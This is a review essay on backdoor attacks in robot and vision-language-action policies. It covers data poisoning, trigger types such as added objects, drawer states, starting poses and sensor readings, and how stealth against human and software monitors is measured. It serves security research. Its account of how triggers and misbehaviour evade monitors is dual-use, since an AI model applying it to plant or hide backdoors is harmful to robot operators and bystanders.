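# Stealth of backdoor triggers in embodied AI: does adding an object to the scene make an attack detectable?

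## How a backdoor in a robot works

A backdoor is a hidden rule planted in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally until its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger, and then it does something its owner did not ask for. In a robot, the backdoor is planted in the policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses and its instructions into its next movements. Robot arms, legged robots and cars can all run on learned policies. Researchers call these machines embodied agents, meaning AI systems that perceive and act in a physical or simulated space.

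Backdoor research goes back to image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they carried a certain sticker. The backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

Suppose a robot arm on a bench sorts red and blue blocks into two trays, using one camera above the bench and another on its wrist. The arm sorts well, but somebody has tampered with its policy so that under one condition it puts the red blocks in the blue tray. That condition might be a printed patch taped to the bench, a mug standing near the trays, a drawer left open, or the pose in which the arm starts. Papers describe triggers similar to all four. *BadVLA* (2025) used a block of pixels and a red mug, *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an open drawer as an example, and *State Backdoor* (Guo,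 Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's starting pose. The wrong movement can be the same in every case, but some triggers leave more for a person at the bench, or a program reading the robot's data, to notice. Guo and colleagues argue that a trigger is harder to detect if it puts no new object in view.

### What the policy takes in and puts out

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions. At each step, the model receives camera images, a written instruction and, for robot arms, the robot's own readings, such as its joint angles. It returns a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the chunk, the model receives new inputs, and the cycle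 repeats until the task ends. Most of these models use only the current inputs, not earlier frames.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used a setup much like the sorting bench. Their small arm picked up a Lego brick and placed it on a black square. Its policy took an overhead image, a wrist image, a sentence and the positions of the arm's six joints as input, and output a series of new positions for those joints.

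The model learns all this by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control while a computer records, moment by moment, the images, the instruction, the joint readings and the person's movements. Each recording is called a demonstration, or episode. Training then adjusts the model until its output for each recorded input is close to what the person did. The procedure includes no check that the recorded movement was the right one. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) singles out this gap as the weakness an attacker can exploit.

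Few users record all the training data themselves because these models need so much of it. Kadam and Parsa list 970,000 episodes for OpenVLA, a widely used open model, and about 10,000 hours of recordings for another, π0. Users usually download a published model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on demonstrations from their own robot. Bühler and Schutera did this with 320 fifteen-second episodes, or eighty minutes of recordings. Some newer systems also improve by reinforcement learning from their own attempts.

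### Two ways in

An attacker can tamper with the demonstrations, which is called data poisoning. The attacker adds a few recordings in which the trigger, here a mug, is present and the recorded movement is wrong. The model then learns to put red blocks in the red tray unless the mug is present, in which case it puts them in the blue one. Because the two behaviors apply to different inputs, the model can learn the second without getting worse at the first.

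Planting a backdoor may take very few tampered recordings. Bühler and Schutera used an odd word in the instruction as their trigger and added three tampered episodes to 320 clean ones. When the word was present, the arm never completed the task and instead went to a fixed position and stayed there. With the word present and only one tampered episode in the data, the arm moved in roughly the right way but succeeded only 6.7% of the time. Without the word, all versions of the policy succeeded in about half their attempts. The experiment covered only one arm, one task and one trigger word. Some of the damage also came from the strange wording rather than the backdoor, because even the policy trained without tampered data succeeded only 27.8% of the time when the word appeared. Even so, the result suggests that people trust shared recordings too much. SmolVLA, the model fine-tuned in the experiment,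 was trained on 22,900 episodes that hobbyists and laboratories had contributed to 481 community datasets.

The other route is to publish a tampered model. The attacker trains a model with the backdoor built in and uploads it. An and colleagues imagine it advertised as a high-performing variant of a known model. Evidence conflicts on whether the user's own fine-tuning would remove the backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survived further training on new tasks, with average attack success still above 90%. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, put the same method through clean fine-tuning, they measured attack success of 31.7% in simulation and 36.6% on a real arm. They explain that *BadVLA* assumes the attacker has some influence over the user's fine-tuning, which seems a strong assumption. But they then built a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning,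 and it kept an attack success of 79.8% on the real arm. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore weakens some backdoors but can't be relied on to remove them.

An attacker plants the rule in a dataset or a model file, perhaps long before the robot reaches its bench. Once the robot is there, somebody has to set the rule off or wait for the trigger to occur by itself. Guo and colleagues describe this person as a maintenance technician, who would have an ordinary reason to reset the arm's joints.

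### Why ordinary tests miss it

A buyer who wants to know whether the sorting arm works will run it many times, with the blocks in different places, and count how often it sorts correctly. None of those runs will include the attacker's mug, except by luck, so the backdoored policy behaves like a sound one and passes. Gu and colleagues described this problem for classifiers in 2017. In their scenario, the buyer measures the network's accuracy on held-back images and accepts it if the score is high enough, and the attacker has trained the network to reach that score.

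Once the trigger appears, the robot can fail in quite different ways. Bühler and Schutera's arm froze. In *BadVLA*, the arm started along its normal path, then drifted away from it as errors built up step by step, until it missed its grasp. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made an arm carry out a different task from the one in its instruction.

The experiment most like the sorting bench is by Zhang and colleagues, who used two commercial industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, to put grey screws in a left-hand container and black screws in a right-hand one. The trigger was a common workshop object placed away from the task area. When it was present, the arm released the black screw mid-lift. The FANUC sorted correctly in 8 of 10 attempts without the trigger, and the attack worked in 9 of 10 attempts with it. For the xArm, both counts were 10 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues don't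 report how often an untampered policy sorted correctly, so we can't tell whether the backdoor contributed to the FANUC's two failures without the trigger.

### Clean success and attack success

Nearly every study of these attacks reports two rates, both measured over rollouts, which are complete attempts by the robot at its task. The clean success rate is the share of rollouts without the trigger in which the robot completes the task. The attack success rate is the share of rollouts with the trigger in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

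Suppose the sorting arm makes 50 attempts with no mug on the bench and sorts correctly in 45, a clean success rate of 90%. It then makes 50 attempts with the mug on the bench. It puts the red block in the blue tray in 40 of them, fumbles the block in 4, and sorts correctly in 6. If the attacker wanted the arm to put the block in the wrong tray, the attack success rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the attacker wanted the arm to fail in any way, the rate is 44 out of 50, or 88%.

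Attack success can be defined in different ways, so the same rollouts have produced two different figures. Published figures differ for the same reason. Li and colleagues distinguish three definitions: the robot fails in any way, the robot stands still, or the robot performs the exact sequence the attacker chose. They point out that the first definition also counts ordinary failures that the attack did not cause.

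*BadVLA* tries to correct for this by bringing in an untampered policy for comparison. Say that policy sorts correctly 92% of the time with no mug and 90% with one, since a strange object can put off an honest policy as well. The backdoored policy scored 90% and 12%. The corrected rate multiplies two terms, with a ceiling of 100%:

(1 − 12/90) × (90/92) ≈ 0.85

The first term is the share of normal success lost when the mug appears, and the second lowers the score for any harm to everyday performance. In one set of simulated tasks, the backdoored policy failed every triggered rollout, yet the paper reports an attack success rate of only 98.2% because clean success fell from 96.7% to 95.0%.

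When authors call an attack stealthy, they often mean that its clean success rate is high. A high clean success rate shows that the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, but neither rate measures whether anyone would notice the mug.

### What changes when the model moves a robot

In a laboratory attack on an image classifier, the model receives a single picture, and the attacker can edit its pixels directly. A robot's model has to pick up the trigger through a real camera, under whatever light there is. Because the wrist camera moves with the arm, a trigger object such as a mug shifts and changes size in the image, and may drop out of the frame. Work on image models suggests that this is a real handicap for the attacker. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that attacks were far less effective when the trigger's place or appearance differed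 from the training images. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), a study of the object detectors used in driving, fixed patterns lost much of their effect when the camera's angle varied and its distance from the trigger ranged from one to five metres.

Physical objects can be effective triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven on people's faces, and all but an earring worked well. The two largest, a bandana and sunglasses, worked especially well when image quality was poor. If the same is true for robots, an attacker has a reason to prefer a large object, which a person would presumably also notice more easily. However, the result may not fully apply to robots. In simulation, *BadVLA* found that the trigger's position hardly mattered and that a patch covering 1% of the image still had a fair effect.

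An attack's success in simulation does not reliably predict its success on a real robot. Li and colleagues tested an earlier attack, meant to make the arm release its grip and stop, on the same type of model in simulation and on a real arm. It worked in 94% of simulated rollouts, where the trigger was a red dot in the image, and in 20% of real ones, where the trigger was a blue cube. Their own attack, which pairs an object with a phrase in the instruction, worked about half the time in both settings. Guo and colleagues give the unreliability of visible objects as a main reason for using the robot's starting pose as the trigger instead, since lighting does not affect joint angle readings.

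A classifier gives its wrong answer at once, but a robot acts over many steps, sometimes hundreds, and each movement changes what its cameras and sensors record next. Small errors can grow this way, but the effect of a trigger can also fade, and anyone watching has time to notice that something is wrong. Triggers also last for different lengths of time. A mug can stay on the bench for the whole rollout, while a starting pose is gone as soon as the arm moves.

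A robot may also share a room with people. Guo and colleagues say a backdoored arm might knock over nearby objects, press too hard on something fragile, or move unpredictably towards a person. People in the room could also witness the attack, whereas there is seldom anyone watching a classifier run on a server.

Finally, a robot's policy has inputs that don't come from a camera. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* that almost all recent VLA models take in the robot's readings of its own state. Over 45 simulated kitchen tasks, these readings raised the average success rate only slightly, from 54.6% without them to 57.7% with the best of five ways of supplying them. But they can influence the robot's actions much more than that gain suggests. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which a policy followed its internal readings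 and continued its task even though the camera showed that it had already failed.

Any of these channels could carry a trigger. *StepTrigger* (2026) uses the contact and pressure readings of a legged robot's feet, and describes earlier work in which the robot's own past commands set off the backdoor. A bystander can't see these numbers, but a program that logs the robot's data could record all of them. The sorting arm's starting pose appears in the log as a row of joint angles, and anyone standing at the bench can also see it.

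## What stealth means, and to whom

Whether anyone would notice a mug on the sorting bench depends on who is looking, what they can see and what they are used to seeing there, so stealth depends on both the attack and the observer. An observer here means any person or program that could detect the attack, together with what it can see and when. An observer's detection rate is the share of attacked cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases it flags. The closer the detection rate is to the false-alarm rate, the stealthier the attack is to that observer.

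### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Suppose a nervous supervisor watches the sorting arm and raises the alarm in 45 of 50 rollouts with the mug on the bench, a detection rate of 90%, and in 44 of 50 rollouts without it, a false-alarm rate of 88%. These alarms are almost no evidence of an attack, because they are nearly as frequent when the mug is absent. A calmer supervisor raises the alarm in 15 of 50 rollouts with the mug (30%) and in 1 of 50 without it (2%). The calmer supervisor misses most of the attacks, but their alarms are worth acting on.

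In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) set a check for unusual robot actions to flag about 10% of normal cases. It flagged 96–98% of triggered cases for Guo and colleagues' starting-pose attack, but only 1–9% for one of Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks, which is no higher than the check's false-alarm rate.

Almost any observer can catch more attacks by flagging more cases, but this also raises more false alarms. In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) expect this problem for a safety monitor on a robot arm, because a strict threshold would keep interrupting normal movements and a loose one would miss their attack. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If 10 out of 1,010 rollouts are attacks, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

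A backdoor can also misfire, which is different from an observer's false alarm. *BEAT* (2025), a study of backdoors in simulated household agents, reports a "false triggering rate", the share of trigger-free scenarios in which the backdoor activates anyway. Misfires are faults in the attack that give observers an extra chance to find it.

### The best any observer could do

This way of defining stealth has a mathematical counterpart in *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), which studies attackers who alter what a software agent observes while it acts. These attacks are not backdoors, but the observer must likewise decide whether a record came from a normal run or an attacked one.

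Let P be the probability distribution of the observer's records in normal runs, and Q the distribution in attacked runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), measures how far apart they are, and is zero when they are identical. Write F for the false-alarm rate and D for the detection rate. Then for every observer who works from those records,

F ln(F/D) + (1 − F) ln((1 − F)/(1 − D)) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

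The left side is zero when D equals F and grows as the two move apart. If the divergence is zero, no observer can do better than guess. If it is 0.02, no method with a false-alarm rate of 3% can detect more than about 8% of attacked cases. But the divergence adds up over independent runs. Over 50 attacked runs it reaches 1, and the limit rises to about 69% for an observer who judges all 50 together, so an attacker who sets off the trigger every day loses much of this protection.

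An attack that is undetectable to one observer may be detectable to another with better records. Franzmeyer and colleagues give a toy example in which an environment starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reverses those proportions, which an observer would notice after enough reports. If the attacker instead misreports every A but only half of the Bs, the reports still show A a third of the time. Two-thirds of the reports are then false, but an observer can't discover this by counting them. An observer who could see the true state would soon detect the attack.

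Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested both human and software observers. Ten people watched videos of two simulated systems, a pole balancing on a cart and a pendulum, and judged whether each matched a normal introductory video. They recognised older attacks with high accuracy, but flagged the new ones about as often as normal videos. With only ten people, this is weak evidence that the two rates are the same. The software observer, tuned to a false-alarm rate of 3%, flagged the older attacks nearly every time but rarely flagged the new ones.

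### Four things an attacker can hide

An attacker may want to hide the trigger in the scene, the tampering in the training data, the backdoor in the model during normal testing, and the misbehaviour once the trigger appears. Hiding one of these does not necessarily hide the others.

Xu and colleagues worked mainly on making the tampered recordings and the misbehaviour hard to notice. Their arm drifts smoothly off course near the end of its reach and just misses the object, which looks like an ordinary error. But the trigger in their simulated tests is a small, opaque red dot that appears briefly in the camera image and is not disguised. Guo and colleagues put nothing new in the scene, but they trained their arm to make the opposite of its normal movements, which someone watching might well notice.

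*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024), a study of language models that make decisions for robots and vehicles, draws part of this distinction by assessing the stealth of the trigger separately from that of the tampered model. An uncommon trigger word in an instruction may seem strange to a user even if the model performs perfectly when the word is absent.

A much stricter standard exists for the backdoor in the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. A black-box tester can only feed the model inputs and read its outputs, while a white-box tester can examine the complete model, including its weights. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier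 that no efficient black-box tester can detect. Such a tester could not find even one input on which the tampered and original models disagree. For certain simple types of model, efficient white-box testers cannot detect the backdoor either.

These proofs cover classifiers, not robot policies. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning, the method behind many robot backdoors, would probably not meet the white-box standard. Even a backdoor that is undetectable in the model file would not hide a trigger object such as a mug, or a robot putting a block in the wrong tray.

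### Who might notice

Observers differ in what they can see and when they see it. Six kinds matter for a robot like the sorting arm:

- A bystander shares the room with the robot and can see things outside every camera's view, but may not know what is normal for this robot and may not be watching.
- An operator watching a video feed knows the task better, but sees only what one camera frames.
- A dataset inspector replays recorded demonstrations before training. The inspector can pause and compare recordings, but has to get through a great many of them and never sees the robot at work.
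- Image-checking software can examine every camera frame on its way to the policy. It has no access to the joint readings.
- A monitor of joint readings and actions works from numbers such as angles, speeds and forces. An unusual pose may stand out there, but a mug does not appear at all.
- A monitor of the model's internal activity tracks the intermediate values that the policy computes between input and output.

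*TrustVLA* (2026) assumes the last kind of observer, a user who can read a published model's internal values while the robot runs and can collect a few clean recordings in the workplace, but has no example of the trigger. It targets triggers that occupy a compact area of the image. A trigger that the software cannot separate from the objects in the task is a borderline case, where *TrustVLA* aims for a safe stop but does not guarantee recovery.

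An observer with good access can still miss an attack by checking for the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a monitor that enforces physical limits will pass a wrong movement that stays within those limits.

### One word for several quantities

Papers on robot backdoors often call an attack stealthy without saying who or what would fail to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues complained in 2022 that experimental work mostly discussed undetectability "in a colloquial way", and the robot studies do the same.

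| Work | What "stealth" refers to | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | People do not notice the trigger at run time | Size of the change in pose; comparison of pictures |
| Zhang and colleagues | The robot works normally without the trigger | Number of successful trigger-free rollouts |
| *BadVLA* | The trigger barely changes the input; elsewhere, the robot works normally without it | A mathematical bound; the clean success rate |
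| *StepTrigger* | Text and image filters miss the trigger | An argument that the evidence lies in foot-pressure readings |
| An and colleagues | Malicious movements resemble normal ones | Comparison of the model's outputs with and without the trigger |
| Xu and colleagues | People replaying recordings, and motion sensors, notice nothing | Ticks and crosses, without rates |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy | Triggered actions stay close to normal ones | Share of triggered cases that an outlier check flags |

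Only the outlier check gives a detection rate that we can compare with a false-alarm rate. The other kinds of support may be sound for their own purposes, but they show different things. For example, Xu and colleagues mark *BadVLA* as failing both human replay and motion-sensor checks, while *BadVLA* presents its attack as stealthy partly because the robot works normally without the trigger, and they could both be right.

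Stealth also means little unless the attack works, because a backdoor that never activates leaves nothing to detect in the robot's behaviour. When Syeda and Elmahallawy rebuilt Xu and colleagues' attack on a different model and dataset, it succeeded in none of their tests, so they did not count its low detection rate as evasion.

### Imperceptible, natural and robust

Three other words often appear close to "stealthy" and are easy to confuse with it.

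Imperceptibility concerns whether a person could see a difference. Work on image attacks commonly approximates it by limiting how much the pixels may change. A trigger can be stealthy without being imperceptible, as with an open drawer, which anyone can see. Imperceptibility also doesn't guarantee stealth, because software may detect differences that people miss. What people see and what software detects can differ widely, as one image pattern from Syeda and Elmahallawy shows. They call the pattern imperceptible when they introduce it but later describe it as visible. Images with the pattern score only 0.457 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. They chose its strength to get past automated detectors, not people, and their outlier check flagged fainter versions more often.

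A natural trigger is one that fits the scene. An and colleagues suggest triggers such as a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a plaid shirt, and argue that people would find them exceptionally hard to detect. That seems plausible for a bystander, but a natural trigger can make the backdoor itself easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of an undetectable backdoor implies that the inputs that activate it must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. If a plaid shirt activates the backdoor, someone will eventually wear one during an acceptance test, which could reveal the backdoor.

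Robustness is the attack's ability to keep working when conditions change or somebody applies a defence. *BadVLA* lists image compression and added noise among the defences that fail to "detect or mitigate" its attack, but neither is a detection method. An attack that still works after compression is robust, but its detection rate remains unknown. Making a trigger more reliable can also make it less stealthy, as with the bandana and sunglasses. Xu and colleagues found that making their red dot mostly transparent lowered attack success from 95.6% to 86.7%.

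### Three test cases

An observer who flags every rollout with a mug in view will detect 100% of attacks triggered by the red mug, whether the robot works in an office or a clean room. If mugs stand near the robot in half of all normal office rollouts, the observer's false-alarm rate there is 50%. In the clean room, where nobody may bring a drink, it is close to zero. The attack is therefore much less stealthy in the clean room, even though the mug, the policy and the observer are the same. An office observer who knew to look for red mugs would raise fewer false alarms, but the attacker is unlikely to reveal the colour.

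Suppose somebody tapes a printed patch to the edge of the bench. The overhead camera that feeds the policy captures it, but the operator's screen shows a different view that leaves it out. Until the arm moves, the operator sees the same picture with or without the patch, so their detection rate for the trigger must equal their false-alarm rate. The trigger is therefore stealthy to the operator, but they may still notice the misbehaviour a few seconds later, when the arm drops a red block into the blue tray. Software that checks the overhead images could detect the patch, and a bystander could see it by looking at the bench.

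Finally, the trigger could be a starting pose in which the arm's elbow is slightly higher than usual. Everyone at the bench can see the pose, but nobody finds it odd because the arm rarely starts in exactly the same position. Guo and colleagues say that their pose trigger introduces no visible changes, but their argument needs only the weaker claim that people would not think it strange. If that holds, a bystander flags triggered and normal starts equally often, so the trigger is stealthy even though they can see it. A monitor of joint readings could do better if normal starting poses vary by less than the attacker's change. But if technicians routinely leave the elbow anywhere within ten degrees, a shift of five degrees looks normal in the readings too.

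## What counts as adding an object to the scene

A mug placed on the sorting bench is clearly an added object, while a robot arm that starts with its elbow slightly high adds nothing to the scene. Many published triggers are harder to classify. The attacker may lay a sheet of paper on the floor, leave a box of cookies among the groceries, open a drawer, or wait for someone in a particular shirt to walk past. An added-object trigger requires placing something in the scene that was not there before. An object-state trigger is a particular condition of an object already present, such as a drawer being open. A robot-state trigger is a particular value in the robot's own readings, such as its joint angles. These terms cover most triggers, but some triggers fit two of them and a few fit none.

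### Drawn, printed and placed triggers

Some triggers exist only in the image data. In *BadVLA*, for example, software draws a block of pixels into the picture that the policy receives. Someone standing beside the robot can't see the trigger, although a white square would be obvious to anyone viewing the altered picture. However, the attacker needs a way to change images between the camera and the model. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* that such precise manipulation is less feasible on a real car than putting an object in the street.

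Using an object instead of a pixel patch as the trigger barely reduces attack success, at least in simulation. Li and colleagues ran the *BadVLA* attack on three VLA models with a pixel patch and with a red mug. They counted any task failure as a successful attack. Average attack success was 98.75–100% with the patch and 98.05–98.65% with the mug. *BadVLA* also tried a stick, which reached 98.3% on some tasks but lowered clean success on one set of tasks from 96.7% to 93.3%. The paper suggests that a trigger's visibility may affect the balance between attack strength and stealth, but nobody tested how easy the stick was to spot.

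The trigger can also be a small patch printed on paper. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) laid one on the floor along the route of a TurtleBot3, a wheeled robot that steers by camera and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances). In real runs without the patch, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of attempts, against 91.1% for an untampered policy. With the patch, it did what the attacker wanted (turning, stopping or driving straight at an obstacle) in 83.5% of attempts. Three earlier attacks succeeded in 21.3% to 57.0% of attempts on the same robot. Huang and colleagues attribute those lower rates to the LiDAR readings, which the attacker can't control and which differ from run to run even when the patch is the same.

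The floor patch is an object added to the room, and anyone who looks down can see it. The camera records it too, but a flat sheet of paper hardly alters the distances the LiDAR measures. Even a sensitive monitor would therefore have almost no evidence of the trigger if it used only LiDAR data. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a person or a program would notice the patch.

Li and colleagues used solid objects as triggers in their own attack: a popcorn container in simulation and a blue cube on a real table, where the arm handled a cup, a plate and some fried chicken. They aimed for triggers that appear "naturally in the scene". A popcorn container among groceries probably fits that description, but a plain blue cube beside fried chicken seems more doubtful, and they didn't ask anyone whether the objects looked natural. An attacker has some freedom to choose an object that fits the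 scene, since in one set of simulated tasks a cup and a wine bottle each gave an attack success rate of 100%, and the popcorn container gave 98.9%.

The attack also used the word "magic" in the instruction. In simulation, the word alone made the robot carry out the attacker's chosen task in 66.7% of rollouts on average, the object alone in 46.2%, and the two together in 58.4%. Adding the object to the word gave people something extra to see and did not raise the success rate.

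### Ordinary objects that fit the room

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose triggers are objects that might well be on the table anyway. The attacker only has to poison the training data. In the paper's example, the instruction asks the arm to put a tin of alphabet soup in a basket, and the trigger is a box of cookies. When the box is there, the arm picks it up and puts it on the right-hand side of the table.

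Because the robot handles the trigger itself in this design, somebody who ignored the cookies at first will notice them once the arm grabs them instead of the soup. The movement may still look competent. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, illustrates the same attack with a "toxic box", which the arm approaches, grasps and carries while the soup and tomato sauce stay where they are. It describes the handling as locally coherent and only the choice of object as wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) also adapts the attack, with a box as the trigger and a set region of the table as its destination. How well such a trigger fits the room depends on which box the attacker picks.

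A compact disc has also served as a trigger for a small desktop robot arm. When the disc was in view, the arm swapped the two objects in its instruction, so when told to "put rubbish in bin", it tried to put the bin in the rubbish.

Ordinary objects on a road include things that move. Ni and colleagues tampered with two general-purpose models that take a road image and produce driving advice in words. Their triggers were a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. With one model, balloons added by software led to advice to accelerate suddenly in 89.5% of test images, compared with 1.1% of images without a balloon. Fire hydrants were less reliable, at 57.8%. In 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons, the advice to accelerate came up 92% of the time.

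The tests used still images, and no car acted on the advice. Ni and colleagues chose objects that could plausibly appear in traffic, which should make them less suspicious. It also means, though, that a child with a balloon could set off the backdoor with no attacker nearby. The balloon would be new to the scene, but nobody would have put it there as part of an attack.

### Objects that were there already

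*Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds no object to the scene. The researchers trained software agents, which follow written directions through photographic scans of real houses, to stop at a certain yoga ball, wall painting or door. All three were already in the houses when they were scanned. The agents stopped every time, in 52 test cases for the ball, 117 for the painting and 104 for the door. The researchers kept the agents on the correct route so that they would reach the trigger, so the 100% rate leaves out cases where an agent would have got lost first.

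One agent reached its destination in 65.93% of attempts with the door backdoor and 65.90% without it, although this count left out the house that contained the trigger. Houses have many doors, so a backdoor that responded to all of them would have ruined normal navigation. The agent must have learned the appearance of one particular door, or something close to it.

He and colleagues imagine an attacker who either has a photograph of an object in the target house or carries in a suitable object of their own. If the yoga ball was already in the house, the trigger adds nothing, but an identical ball brought by the attacker is an added object, even though the camera could record the same picture. Whether a trigger adds an object therefore depends on how it got there, which an observer can tell only by knowing what was in the room before. He and colleagues consider everyday objects highly stealthy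 because they are common, but did not measure their stealth.

An attacker can also use the condition of objects already in the scene as a trigger. On a real robot arm, An and colleagues tried triggers that depended on whether a drawer was open, a marker was capped, or a cup had its lid on. In the cup test, the task was to put a blue bowl on a plate, and the cup played no part in it. The arm completed the task when the cup was uncovered, but when the lid was on, it stopped short of the bowl's rim and closed its gripper without grasping the bowl.

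An and colleagues' other triggers were background features: a white bag, or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. They designed all of these to fit the setting, but somebody still has to put the bag there, so it is an added object, though an unremarkable one. The watch and the shirt come in with a passer-by, who may be the attacker or may know nothing about the attack. They write that the real arm failed consistently when a trigger was present, but they give no success rates for the arm.

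### Conspicuous and inconspicuous triggers compared

An and colleagues do report numbers for simulation, where they compared the white pixel block from *BadVLA* with an upside-down cup and a background feature. They planted each trigger using an adapted version of the *BadVLA* attack and two attacks of their own, one that locks the arm in a fixed pose and one that nudges it off course so that it misses. The table shows attack success averaged over four sets of tasks, counting any task failure as a successful attack.

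| Attack | White pixel block | Upside-down cup | Background feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, adapted | 98.8% | 38.9% | 41.3% |
| Fixed pose | 96.4% | 75.6% | 88.9% |
| Slight nudge | 91.6% | 82.2% | 88.9% |

Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the cup as the trigger, the nudge worked every time in one set of tasks and 64.4% of the time in another. In the second, harder set, the untampered model already failed 14.8% of its attempts, which inflates the attacker's score.

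On average, the inconspicuous triggers worked less well than the white block under all three attacks, and far less well under *BadVLA*. An and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that the *BadVLA* method conflicts with the general training of image models. The method forces the model to represent images with and without the trigger very differently, whereas general training teaches image models to treat an upright cup and an upside-down one as much the same. Their own attacks would avoid this conflict because they act on the part of the model that generates movements.

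These figures measure how well a backdoor works. An and colleagues did not test whether a person would notice something odd in the scenes, or whether a program could pick out the cup or the background feature. Their tests of stealth concern the arm's movements.

The comparison also does not contrast added objects with triggers that add nothing. To test how precisely the policy had learned its trigger, An and colleagues moved the simulated cup to three positions and changed its size. Attack success was at least 95% in every position and stayed above 95% from half size to double size, but fell to 21% when they shrank the cup to a hundredth of its size. Since the cup can be moved and resized this much, it seems to be an extra item in the scene rather than part of the task. The arm failed only about 10% of the time when the cup stood upright or lay on its side, so the policy had learned the cup's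 orientation as well as its presence. But a person who knew the bench might still notice a new cup in any orientation. The real cup with its lid on is a better example of a trigger that adds nothing, but there are no rates for it.

### Conditions that occur in normal operation

The idea of a trigger with no foreign element goes back to *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021), whose agents learn to play simple games by trial and error. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that the agent's environment can produce. In the bat-and-ball game Breakout, it could be the ball reaching one exact position at one exact speed and direction, which can happen in ordinary play. A "simple" trigger is a pattern in observations that the environment cannot produce, such as a greyed-out corner in the picture of a boxing game.

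Ashcraft and Karra's main demonstration uses a grid where the agent has to get past a river of lava to a green square. Each map also contains a short extra line of three lava squares. When this line meets the river to form a cross or a T, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. It reached the green square in 97 of 100 test runs without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 runs with it. Every square in the triggered maps also occurs in normal ones, and only the arrangement differs. Ashcraft and Karra added the extra line to the original game, but they added it to all maps, so its presence doesn't distinguish triggered maps from normal ones.

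They also trained a backdoor into one of several agents that chase a target together. The backdoor triggered when the agent was one step from surrounding the target, and the agent then tended not to take that step. This trigger arises from the agent's own normal play, so nobody has to arrange it.

Ashcraft and Karra hypothesise that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because detection methods usually look for anomalies, but they did not run a detector. Their reasoning holds for a detector that flags only observations the environment could never produce. However, many anomaly detectors flag anything rare, and membership in Ω does not depend on how common an observation is. A lava cross that appeared in one map out of ten thousand would belong to Ω, but such a detector could still flag it.

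The definition is also hard to apply to a real room. A game can display only what its programmers built into it, whereas a camera can record anything someone brings in. By that standard, the red mug, the floor patch and the box of cookies are all in-distribution, and a pattern drawn into the image file is the only trigger so far that clearly is not. For a robot, it seems more useful to ask how often the trigger condition arises during normal work at that site. A drawer that is often open helps hide the attack, as mugs do in an office, but the backdoor will then also activate unintentionally in many normal rollouts.

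The attacker wants a condition that looks normal but rarely occurs by accident. Combining two conditions may help, since each can be common even if the combination is rare. Li and colleagues paired an object with a word, and Syeda and Elmahallawy paired the arm's starting pose with words in the instruction.

### No object, no visible change, no access

When authors write that a trigger needs no change to the scene, they may mean that it adds no object, that nothing visible changes, or that nobody needs physical access to the room or the robot to set it off. A trigger can have any of these properties without the others.

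A trigger can be visible without adding an object to the scene. Anyone can see that a drawer is open, for example, but somebody has to open it. An arm's starting pose is also visible to people at the bench. Setting the pose by hand takes physical access to the arm, although an attacker who could send the arm commands over a network would not need to touch it. A passer-by's plaid shirt does add something new and easy to see, but the attacker can be miles away if a stranger happens to wear one.

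The door in He and colleagues' scanned house has all three properties: it was already there, it looks the same as before, and nobody has to visit the house on the day of the attack. But the attacker can't control the timing, because the agent stops whenever its route leads past that door. A pattern drawn into the image file also leaves the room untouched, but the attacker needs access to the robot's data, and the altered image may look very strange.

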